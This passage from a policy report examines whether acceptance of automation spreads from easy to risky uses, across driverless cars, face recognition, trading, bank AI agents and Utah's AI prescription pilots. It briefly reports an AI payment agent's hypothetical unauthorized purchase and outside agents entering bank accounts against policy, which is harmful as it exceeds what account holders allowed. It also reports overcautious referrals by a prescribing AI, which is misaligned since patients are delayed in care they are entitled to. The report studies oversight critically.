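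Waymo and Amazon's Zoox were both expanding by June 2024, according to Tech Brew (2024), and an opinion piece in Traffic Technology Today argues that the affair did not harm Waymo. Other companies might have expected to share the damage, since the Los Angeles Times (2023) had reported that two competitors, Zoox and Motional, would probably face more scrutiny, and experiments by Longoni and colleagues found that one algorithm's failure made people more suspicious of another.

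One possible reason for the recovery is that Cruise's misleading account to regulators was the company's own failure, which gave people little reason to suspect another company's software. Waymo may also have driven better. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The general public may have remained more suspicious than regulators were.

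### How Waymo's permission widened and narrowed

Waymo expanded in stages, by place and by type of road. It generally runs trials on closed courses and phased tests on public roads before admitting passengers (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

Permission can nevertheless become easier to extend over time. In August 2026, CPUC staff approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger area and a new vehicle. The DMV had already approved the expansion itself. The staff relied on decisions the commission had made in 2020 and 2021, as their letter shows (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the approval covered more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles and added Sacramento and San Diego. A standing procedure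 saves work, but it can also mean that nobody reconsiders the original decisions. Cities have little power to do so, because state law gives most of the authority to state agencies.

By November 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities. It had begun offering freeway rides to the public a year earlier, after several years of driving on California's freeways without public passengers. Its evidence therefore came from freeways as well as city streets.

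That evidence had not revealed an important weakness: Waymo's cars had trouble with construction zones. In May 2026, Waymo stopped using freeways because of this problem. It also recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, or entered one at speed because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

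Waymo later resumed freeway rides, but on November 5 three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. On November 11, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways until the company shows it has corrected the problems. The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

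Unlike NASA with its damaged O-rings, the DMV treated repeated near misses as evidence of danger. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* explains that the DMV imposed the freeway ban by adding a restriction to Waymo's permit instead of suspending it, so the company could keep operating on city streets. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, a step the DMV could not have ordered.

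Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles at the end of November over errors involving closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Regulators and the company could act because the errors happened in public, sometimes on video, whereas a lender's wrongful loan refusals happen out of public view.

### Face recognition

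Police used face recognition years before it became common in consumer products. Police in Tampa, Florida, scanned the crowd with it at the Super Bowl in January 2001. Popular photo software began grouping pictures by face around 2008, and Apple introduced face unlocking for the iPhone in 2017. Consumers' comfort with the technology therefore had no part in its introduction to policing. Early police use stalled because the technology worked badly. Tampa dropped a later street-camera system in 2003 after it had produced no arrests.

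Consumer services later helped police, mainly by supplying photographs. Clearview AI built its search tool from billions of pictures copied from social media and other websites, and hundreds of police agencies had used it by early 2020. People who posted pictures for their friends had not agreed to their use in policing.

Success on phones is also poor evidence for police searches, because the two tasks differ. A phone compares a face with its owner's, while a police search may compare it with millions of others. Apple puts the chance that a random stranger could unlock someone's iPhone at less than one in a million. If a police system had an error rate of exactly one in a million per comparison and searched 10 million faces, the expected number of false matches would be:

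10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

The person police are looking for might not be among the results of a face recognition search. Human review is supposed to catch such errors, and many departments treat a match only as a lead. But in January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after a search matched a blurry store video to his old driver's license photo. Before the arrest, officers put his picture in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had seen only the video. The contractor picked him out, which seemed to confirm the match independently but relied on the same video. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face recognition match or on a lineup that directly followed one.

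Opposition did stop some uses of face recognition. San Francisco banned its agencies from using it in 2019, and Boston followed in 2020. Amazon paused sales of its face recognition software to police the same year. Facebook shut down its photo-tagging system in 2021, ending a familiar, low-stakes use while police use continued.

Some of the bans on facial recognition did not last. New Orleans restricted its use in December 2020 but allowed police to use it for violent crimes in 2022, amid concern about rising crime. The same year, Virginia replaced a near-total ban on local police use with a set of conditions. These reversals owed more to fear of crime and pressure from police than to people getting used to unlocking their phones with their faces.

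New Orleans police may not have followed even the looser rules. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that a private camera network had been sending officers live alerts about people on a watch list, although the rules allowed searches only for specific suspects. The police chief had paused the alerts shortly before the report. This is closer to function creep than to acceptance transfer, because officers went from searching for a suspect after a crime to watching for people in real time, and the city council had never approved the change.

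### The cases compared

| Case | Order of uses | Did early success help? | Human checks | What stopped or reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner automation | Level flight, then landing and route management | Yes, but landing needed its own proof | Crew fell to two; some skills declined | Two-pilot rule has held |
| Solo cruising | Short naps, then a proposal for longer solo periods | It supported the proposal | Would lose the second pilot's checks | EASA found no proof of equal safety |
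| Assisted driving | Help with speed, then steering | Yes, within the same cars | Attention faded with use | Investigations and recalls, but use continues |
| Driverless taxis | Supervised tests, then city streets and freeways | Partly; each setting also had tests | Safety drivers removed | Cruise closed; Waymo lost California's freeways |
| Face recognition | Police trials before phones | Mainly through photographs and better software | Reviewers sometimes trusted false matches | Local bans, some later relaxed |

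The table shows that expansion is not inevitable, because regulators have refused or withdrawn permission even for technologies that people already used widely. It also shows that refusals are not always permanent. But five cases can't show how often expansion happens, especially since two are about flying, two are about driving, and all five are well known. Even if they were a random sample in which two had stopped, the true share of technologies that stop could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%.

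The cases support some parts of sequential normalization better than others. They support the claim that people become worse at supervising reliable machines, which happened in both cockpits and cars. They offer much less evidence that acceptance spreads between unrelated fields, because automation in aircraft and cars stayed within those industries, and police tried face recognition before most consumers had it.

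Acceptance of AI agents could spread differently from acceptance of earlier technologies, because the same model can write code and assess loans, while an autopilot could only fly aircraft. The earlier cases are therefore a poor basis for ruling out that accepting AI in low-stakes work leads to accepting it in riskier work. A better historical test would take every proposal to move a technology into riskier work, including those that failed, and check whether technologies with a good record in easier work were accepted more often than those without one.

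## Finance: from automated trading to agents that move money

Financial markets let machines make fast decisions long before coding agents existed. The New York Stock Exchange began routing orders to its trading floor electronically in 1976, and by the 1980s investment firms were using computers to trade whole baskets of shares. In 1997, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced the E-mini, an all-electronic contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. By 2010, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, accounted for around half of US share trading by most estimates.

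This history fits poorly with sequential normalization, because trading firms automated before AI became ordinary in offices. They did so because machines were faster and cheaper than people. The hypothesis can at most help explain the adoption of newer systems, agents built on language models, which can pay a bill or assess a borrower from instructions in plain English. But automated trading does show what happened to human checks when machines became too fast for them.

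### Two failures at machine speed

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the two regulators that investigated. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

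Trading volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 30,000, it would try to sell 2,700, even though no new long-term buyers had arrived. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net position of high-frequency traders and other short-term dealers never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

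The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. The trouble had already spread to individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later canceled those trades, so there is no single figure for the loss.

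The fund's software had followed its instructions. Someone had approved a plan with no price limit. Users of coding agents seem to examine plans more carefully than single actions, but this doesn't help if nobody notices what a plan leaves out.

Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, had a more ordinary software fault. According to the SEC (2013), Knight had left an unused function in the program that sent its orders to market, and broke that function when it moved some code in 2005. In the summer of 2012, it installed an update incorrectly, which allowed new orders to trigger the old function. The program no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders.

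On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital's automated trading system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with several billion dollars' worth of unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The disaster began with a code update, which is supposed to be low-stakes work.

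### Limits instead of approval

Nobody could have approved Knight's orders one at a time, since they averaged about 1,500 a second. Regulators instead required automatic checks, with limits that people set in advance.

The most direct safeguard is a pre-trade risk limit, which blocks an order before it reaches the exchange if it would push a firm or customer over a set amount. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have such limits. Knight was already subject to the rule when its program failed. The SEC found that Knight had not connected the account receiving the unwanted shares to automatic controls on the firm's total exposure. Knight also had no check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones, which would have shown the mismatch between 4 million and 212. In its own reviews, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as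 intended, without considering what would happen if the program malfunctioned.

Circuit breakers halt trading when prices move too far. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, called for "deep breath mechanisms" in his *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. US exchanges introduced halts for individual shares within weeks of the flash crash and later replaced them with price bands. For most large companies, the band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. A share averaging $40 can therefore trade between $38 and $42, and trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds. But on August 24, 2015, nearly 1,300 of these halts made it hard for traders to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading.

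In 2014, the SEC also adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and other important trading platforms to test their systems and report failures. It does not cover brokers in general, a gap that WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* pointed out while the rule was still a proposal. Since 2018, the European Union has gone further by requiring firms that trade by algorithm to test their algorithms and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU.

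So human approval of each order disappeared, but oversight arguably became stricter. This is some evidence against the claim that checks must weaken as autonomy grows. It took two public failures to bring about the stricter checks, though, and they suit trading unusually well because a computer can measure price, quantity and total exposure. It is much harder for a computer to measure whether a purchase is what the customer wanted.

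### Agents that pay

Suppose the furniture firm gives an agent a card with a limit of $5,000 a month and tells it to buy packaging, but the agent spends $3,000 on office computers. The payment goes through because it is under the limit, even though nobody authorized the purchase. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes this problem and reports that financial technology companies are designing cards for different kinds of authority, from a single transaction to a recurring budget. A single-transaction card limits the loss to one purchase, whereas with a recurring budget the same misunderstanding could cost the firm up to $5,000 every month until somebody checks the statement and notices.

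Banks face the same difficulty with consumers. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper told it to buy (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). In *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, Adams (2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared way of identifying agents. Identifying agents would help against impostors, but a bank would also need a record of the shopper's instructions to tell whether the agent had understood them.

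Without that record, it is unclear who bears the loss. Under US rules on electronic transfers, a customer who promptly reports a payment made with a stolen card or password usually loses no more than $50. But if the customer gave someone access to the account, that person's payments generally count as authorized until the customer tells the bank otherwise. Legislators wrote this exception for people, such as a relative who borrows a debit card. If the same reasoning applies to agents, a customer who shares a password with one may have to pay for its mistakes.

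Several of the largest US banks have responded by keeping outside agents away from customers' money. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that try to log in with customers' passwords because, as its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, put it, "You don't want rogue agents" (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes similar limits at those banks. Citi lets customers share read-only information through certain approved services, but agents can't log in or make transactions. Bank of America wants a person to approve any money leaving an account, and is keeping its restrictions while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorizes. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that banks have still detected agents entering accounts, and even attempting transactions, in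 breach of their policies.

Safety is not the banks' only motive for these refusals, so they are weaker evidence of a barrier between fields than they appear. An agent could move a customer's idle cash to wherever it earns the most. Albu cites a warning from the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that agents could find accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%, while the average US checking account pays 0.1%. On $10,000, the customer would earn at least $320 more a year. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost the banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. A bank with that much to lose would have reason to keep agents out even if they never made a mistake. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, which suggests that the safety concerns are real too.

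Card networks have the opposite incentive, since they earn money when agents buy things. In PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, argues that consumers will let agents pay for them only after gaining confidence through use. This is a deliberate plan to build acceptance gradually, but only for purchases. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that shoppers still want to make the final click themselves.

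### Trading, credit and compliance

Ordinary investors can now have an agent prepare their trades. In August 2026, the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Hong reports that these assistants can analyze a portfolio and place trades if the customer approves each one, but they can't make payments or withdraw money. The worst they can do is therefore lose money on an investment the customer approved, and the customer would normally bear that loss. Approving each trade is practical for someone saving for retirement, who might make two a month, but a customer whose agent proposes fifty a day could become as inattentive as the paid testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

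Banks have relied on statistical credit scores for decades, so computers were influencing loans well before language models arrived. A lender loses money if it approves a bad loan, but if it wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant bears the harm. US lenders that use AI must still give refused applicants specific reasons.

EU data protection law also bars firms, including lenders, from making significant decisions about people by computer alone, with some exceptions. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an officer sign whatever the score suggests. Britain loosened its version of the rule in 2025, letting firms automate more decisions if people can contest them and get a human to step in. A loan applicant there may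 now get a human check only after being refused, and only by asking for it.

In banking, software has long had the most freedom to act alone in fraud detection, because a bank has to decide whether to accept a card payment while the customer waits. A wrong refusal is embarrassing at the till but usually easy to fix. Compliance work is slower. For example, before opening an account for a company, a bank must find out who owns the company and check the owners' identity documents.

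Goldman Sachs has used Anthropic's Claude to build agents for this work and for trade accounting. Its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, says in American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* that fixed rules already handle most cases and the agents are for exceptions, such as an identity document that is about to expire. The agents read documents and decide whether to ask for another. People stay involved, and Goldman's existing accounting and compliance systems keep the official records. The bank remains accountable to its regulators for the agents' mistakes.

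Argenti expects the same staff to handle five to ten times as many cases. At ten times, an analyst who now spends half an hour on each of 16 cases a day would have three minutes for each of 160. That may be enough time to make a decision if the agent has already collected the documents, but it is probably too little to notice that the agent overlooked an owner. A program can check some outputs without a human, for example by comparing a payment amount with the bank's ledger, but there is often no similar record of who owns a company.

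### What supervisors expect

The main US guidance on banks' use of models dated from 2011 and asked banks to test whether each model suited its business use. Three federal agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026, and withdrew older guidance on credit scoring and a statement on models for detecting money laundering, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). One of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, expects the new guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

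This left a gap just as banks were adopting agents. The agencies' reason was that the technology was too new, not that they had got used to it, so this doesn't look like normalization. They also planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. Others wanted faster action. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state bank supervisors gave their examiners questions to ask and risk levels to assign. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general called on Congress to act. By October, banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). US and European supervisors were also examining whether banks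 could recover from a serious disruption, according to *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for agents, using the Trump administration's term for all AI, "Super Intelligence". Under this framework, a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, while the system's technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This conflicts directly with acceptance transfer, because an examiner would learn little from a model's skill at coding about how closely the bank should supervise it when it handles money.

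Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the framework. A bank may assess each use before it begins and again after any important change, considering whether mistakes are reversible and how much autonomy the agent has. The framework distinguishes prior approval from monitoring, and monitoring counts only if the person has the "practical ability to intervene". Someone watching Knight's orders go by at 1,500 a second would not have had that ability. The framework creates no enforceable requirements, so a bank that skipped the assessment would not break a rule, though it would face difficult questions from an examiner.

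Britain has similar expectations for larger banks. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, has expected them to state what each model is for and have people independent of its developers validate it. The Financial Conduct Authority, which protects consumers, has preferred to apply its existing rules to AI, including those that make named senior managers responsible for their part of a firm.

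The EU has the most binding rules for AI that judges whether a person is creditworthy. Its AI Act classes these systems as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Their makers must test them for that purpose and design them so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The Act does not class an agent as high-risk for making payments.

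All three jurisdictions therefore point banks towards evidence from the new use, some more strongly than others. None of these rules lets a bank rely on a good record in software or customer service instead of that evidence.

### Whether success in coding counts

Goldman comes closest to stating the argument that sequential normalization predicts. Its developers had been using Claude with Cognition's coding agent, Devin, for about two years. Argenti told American Banker that this "gave us the confidence" that Claude could carry out autonomous tasks as well as suggest code. He also described expanding its use from developers to operations and eventually to helping staff who deal with clients.

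This is evidence that acceptance transfers from one kind of work to another, and it comes from an executive explaining an actual decision. Anthropic benefits from this reasoning, since it has built Claude's reputation with large companies partly on coding performance, according to Fortune (2026). Goldman also has an interest in that reputation because it is a partner in a $1.5 billion joint venture with Anthropic that helps mid-sized companies use Claude.

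But success in coding seems to have persuaded Goldman only to try the agents under supervision. Engineers from both companies watched how staff did the work and redesigned it with specialists from the bank. Some of the inference from coding to compliance was reasonable, since an agent that can follow long instructions can probably read ownership documents too, though it may not notice a forged one. Argenti gave no accuracy figures for the compliance work, so outsiders can't tell how much the case for the agents rested on results there rather than in coding.

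At the large banks, however, familiarity with AI at work has not overcome concerns about the liability, security and deposit risks of outside agents. Citi gives its developers AI to help write code, and JPMorgan gives all its employees a set of language-model tools, but neither lets a customer's agent make a payment from inside an account. JPMorgan's refusal may be temporary, since the bank says it is building tools to protect customers and will keep outside agents out until they are ready.

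Lending will be a harder test for Goldman than compliance. Argenti wants agents to turn agreements hundreds of pages long into a form a credit committee can use. The committee would still make the decision, but members who read only the agent's version would depend on what it kept. If the agent leaves out a clause that lets the borrower delay repayment, the omission won't show up in any ledger. Goldman would have to compare a sample of the agent's versions with the full agreements to find such omissions.

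## Medicine: from repeat prescriptions to first prescriptions

Medicine had autonomous machines before it had AI agents, and two of them fared very differently. In April 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system that could diagnose a disease without a clinician reading the image. Clinic staff photograph the eyes of a patient with diabetes, and the software checks for retinal damage that can lead to blindness. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to retest in 12 months.

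IDx-DR gained permission through a trial of the task it would perform, without needing a good record in easier work. Its maker tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where it correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without. The permission covered only what the trial had tested. It did not cover glaucoma, for example, even though a photograph of the eye can also show signs of that disease.

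Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine, gave healthy adults a sedative during colonoscopies and similar examinations, and cut the dose if their oxygen fell too low. The FDA first rejected it, then approved it in 2013 on condition that an anesthesia professional was immediately available. Anesthesiologists had campaigned against it, and even after approval few hospitals bought it. The company stopped selling it in 2016.

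The FDA judged both machines on trials of the work they would do. A Utah state agency has let companies gather much of that kind of evidence while treating patients.

### What Utah allowed

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first program in the country to let an AI legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. The system covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

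A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system compares this with a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If nothing looks wrong, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor.

The law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed an exemption. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The state promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company follows the agreement. It gave similar protection to doctors whose only role in a renewal is to be named as the prescriber. A patient could therefore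 receive pills under the name of a doctor who never looked at the case, although patients keep their right to sue.

Human review loosens in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

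In the first phase, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes out. The second phase is a weaker check because the doctor reviews the prescription only afterwards, but a doctor who spots a mistake the next day can still call the patient before they have taken most of a 90-day supply. In the third phase, doctors don't review most renewals.

The threshold of 250 applies to the whole system, not to each drug or group of drugs. This matters because the drugs differ so much in risk: the original list included vitamin D as well as blood thinners. Suppose a drug accounts for one renewal in 200, and each patient renews one drug. The chance that none of the first 250 patients asks for it is:

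0.995²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.29

So there would be a 29% chance that the AI started issuing renewals of that drug before a doctor had checked one. The list has 192 drugs, and a few very common ones make up much of the total, so many of the others are probably at least this rare.

The agreement lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. In April, state officials told the medical licensing board in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving on, but the officials decide what counts as consistent. They don't seem to have rushed, since the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, whereas the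 agreement requires doctors to review all of them. If the state adopts the 10% check, it will have weakened the review before the second phase begins.

### The first results

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

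For every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals, and doctors would question about 65 of them. A second doctor reviewed the questioned cases and often agreed with the AI. If a renewal counts as appropriate when either doctor approved it, the agreement rate rises from 91% to 97%, leaving about 22 of the 720 that neither doctor approved.

The 97% is the less informative figure, because a second opinion that doctors seek only after a disagreement can raise the rate but never lower it. The second doctor would also have to examine some of the renewals the first doctor approved to find out how many of those approvals were wrong.

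The result also calls for caution because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so they might not have known if it had failed to ask about a symptom. High agreement can also mean that reviewers are not looking closely. The state has since begun an independent review, which could help with the small sample and the reviewers' ties to Doctronic if it covers enough cases. It will help with missing information only if the reviewers can see more than the AI did.

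The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that no serious safety incidents had come to the state's attention after about three months. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between the AI and its doctors as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. These findings all come from an AI working with a doctor's approval, so they don't show what would happen without it.

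The AI's caution is a safeguard, but the state and the company seem to view it differently. State officials called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said they were in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a physician who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it eliminated every referral that doctors considered overcautious, referrals would fall from 28% of cases to about 19%. That would save patients time, but only if the company could remove the needless referrals without removing necessary ones.

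### Is a refill paperwork or medicine?

Doctronic's proposal to the state describes refills as "repetitive administrative tasks" and suggests that lower-risk encounters deserve less regulatory scrutiny. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a clinical decision about the dose, side effects and whether the drug still works. Whether the pilot began in low-stakes work, and may later move to something riskier, depends on which description is right. If the board is right, the pilot began in high-stakes work that had been mislabeled as administrative.

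Each description fits some of the drugs. Renewing an allergy tablet for a healthy adult is close to paperwork, unlike renewing flecainide, which controls an irregular heartbeat and was on the original list. An AI that handles both has to recognize when a request is no longer routine, for example because the patient's kidneys have begun to fail.

It may not have the information to do so, because the database it uses shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not test results or doctors' notes. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make access to full health records, or a free video appointment, a condition of renewal. It decided that Doctronic should encourage patients to accept one or the other, but let them decline both.

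The Office reasoned in part that the health system already allows something similar. In most states, pharmacists can give emergency refills without seeing a full record, and busy clinics often approve requests with little individual review. The Office called the pharmacists' rules a "pre-existing precedent". It also said the precedent is imperfect, because a local pharmacist may know the patient and a doctor in an emergency room can examine them. It acknowledged that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for.

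The Office also relied on the drug list, which it said excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposed requiring blood tests for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list. This weakens the argument that full records would add little once the riskiest drugs are excluded.

The main argument for the pilot is access to care. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, by one estimate in the memorandum, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Running out of blood pressure pills during that wait is dangerous, so requiring a doctor's visit carries risks too. Doctronic and the state both cite estimates that link failure to take medicines as prescribed to around 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and at least $100 billion in health spending.

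Those totals are much larger than anything a refill service could prevent. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes people who can't afford the drug. A refill service can't help them, or people who stop taking a drug because it makes them sick. After three months, the state had heard of benefits such as round-the-clock service and help in several languages, but did not yet have "robust evidence" of them.

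Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, thinks the pilot deserves serious analysis but sees several gaps. Doctors use the end of a prescription to get patients to come in, and may then find an unrelated problem. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarizes her concern that patients who renew online will miss this chance for preventive care. An agreement rate doesn't measure that loss, because the renewal may be correct. Patients without a regular doctor, who could benefit most from the pilot, have fewer such visits to lose.

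Mello also objected that nobody had planned an independent evaluation and that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm. Under those terms, the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and damages were capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Treating internal bleeding after a mistaken renewal could cost a patient far more than that in a day.

Professional bodies have mostly asked for stronger checks. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the licensing board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight, and Medical Economics (2026) reports that the American Medical Association wanted clinicians to remain central to prescribing. The AI could take over work done by these groups' members, just as Sedasys could have taken over work done by anesthesiologists. That is a reason to examine their arguments carefully, but it doesn't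 change the fact that the evaluation was missing.

The licensing board went further and asked the state to suspend the pilot, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch. Officials refused the next day, saying a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That answer was reasonable for the first phase, but it doesn't apply to the later ones.

Even so, the criticism seems to have had some effect. The state started its independent review and set up a joint working group with the board. In the May memorandum, the Office proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause, lift the damages cap for renewals and stop renewing flecainide. For three drugs that raise the risk of bleeding, it proposed screening questions before each refill and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. These proposals would tighten oversight after people had begun using the system, the opposite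 of what normalization of deviance predicts. But the pilot was still new and under intense scrutiny, and drift usually begins later.

### Did each new use start again?

Doctronic's pilot included psychiatric medication from the start. The original drug list includes common antidepressants such as sertraline and fluoxetine, and patients taking them count towards the same 250 as patients taking antacids. Some antidepressants can be unsuitable for people with bipolar disorder, and the Office's memorandum gives a recent bipolar diagnosis as an example of something that a full health record might reveal but a patient might not mention. Legion, a psychiatric care company, has a separate pilot, one of four covered in Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

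In October 2026, Utah announced three AI pilots, two of which go beyond refills. Nolla Health's AI can issue first prescriptions for acne, based on photographs of the patient's face and answers to set questions. It serves adults only, can't treat severe acne and chooses from approved topical treatments. Expect Fitness plans to have an AI design exercise and care plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and August AI plans to authorize routine refills. Neither had begun by early October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually provide drugs or care plans without human review.

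If acceptance had simply carried over from Doctronic, Nolla might have started with review after the fact. It started with full prior approval, but for fewer patients:

| | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews each prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 500 patients, daily |
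| Doctor reviews only a sample | 5–10% each month | A weekly sample |
| Terms may disclaim liability for harm | Not expressly banned in the agreement | Banned |

The shorter first stage gives weaker evidence. If doctors find no serious errors in 250 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or 3% if they review only 100. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier real cases. This evidence is from the right task, though it comes from the company.

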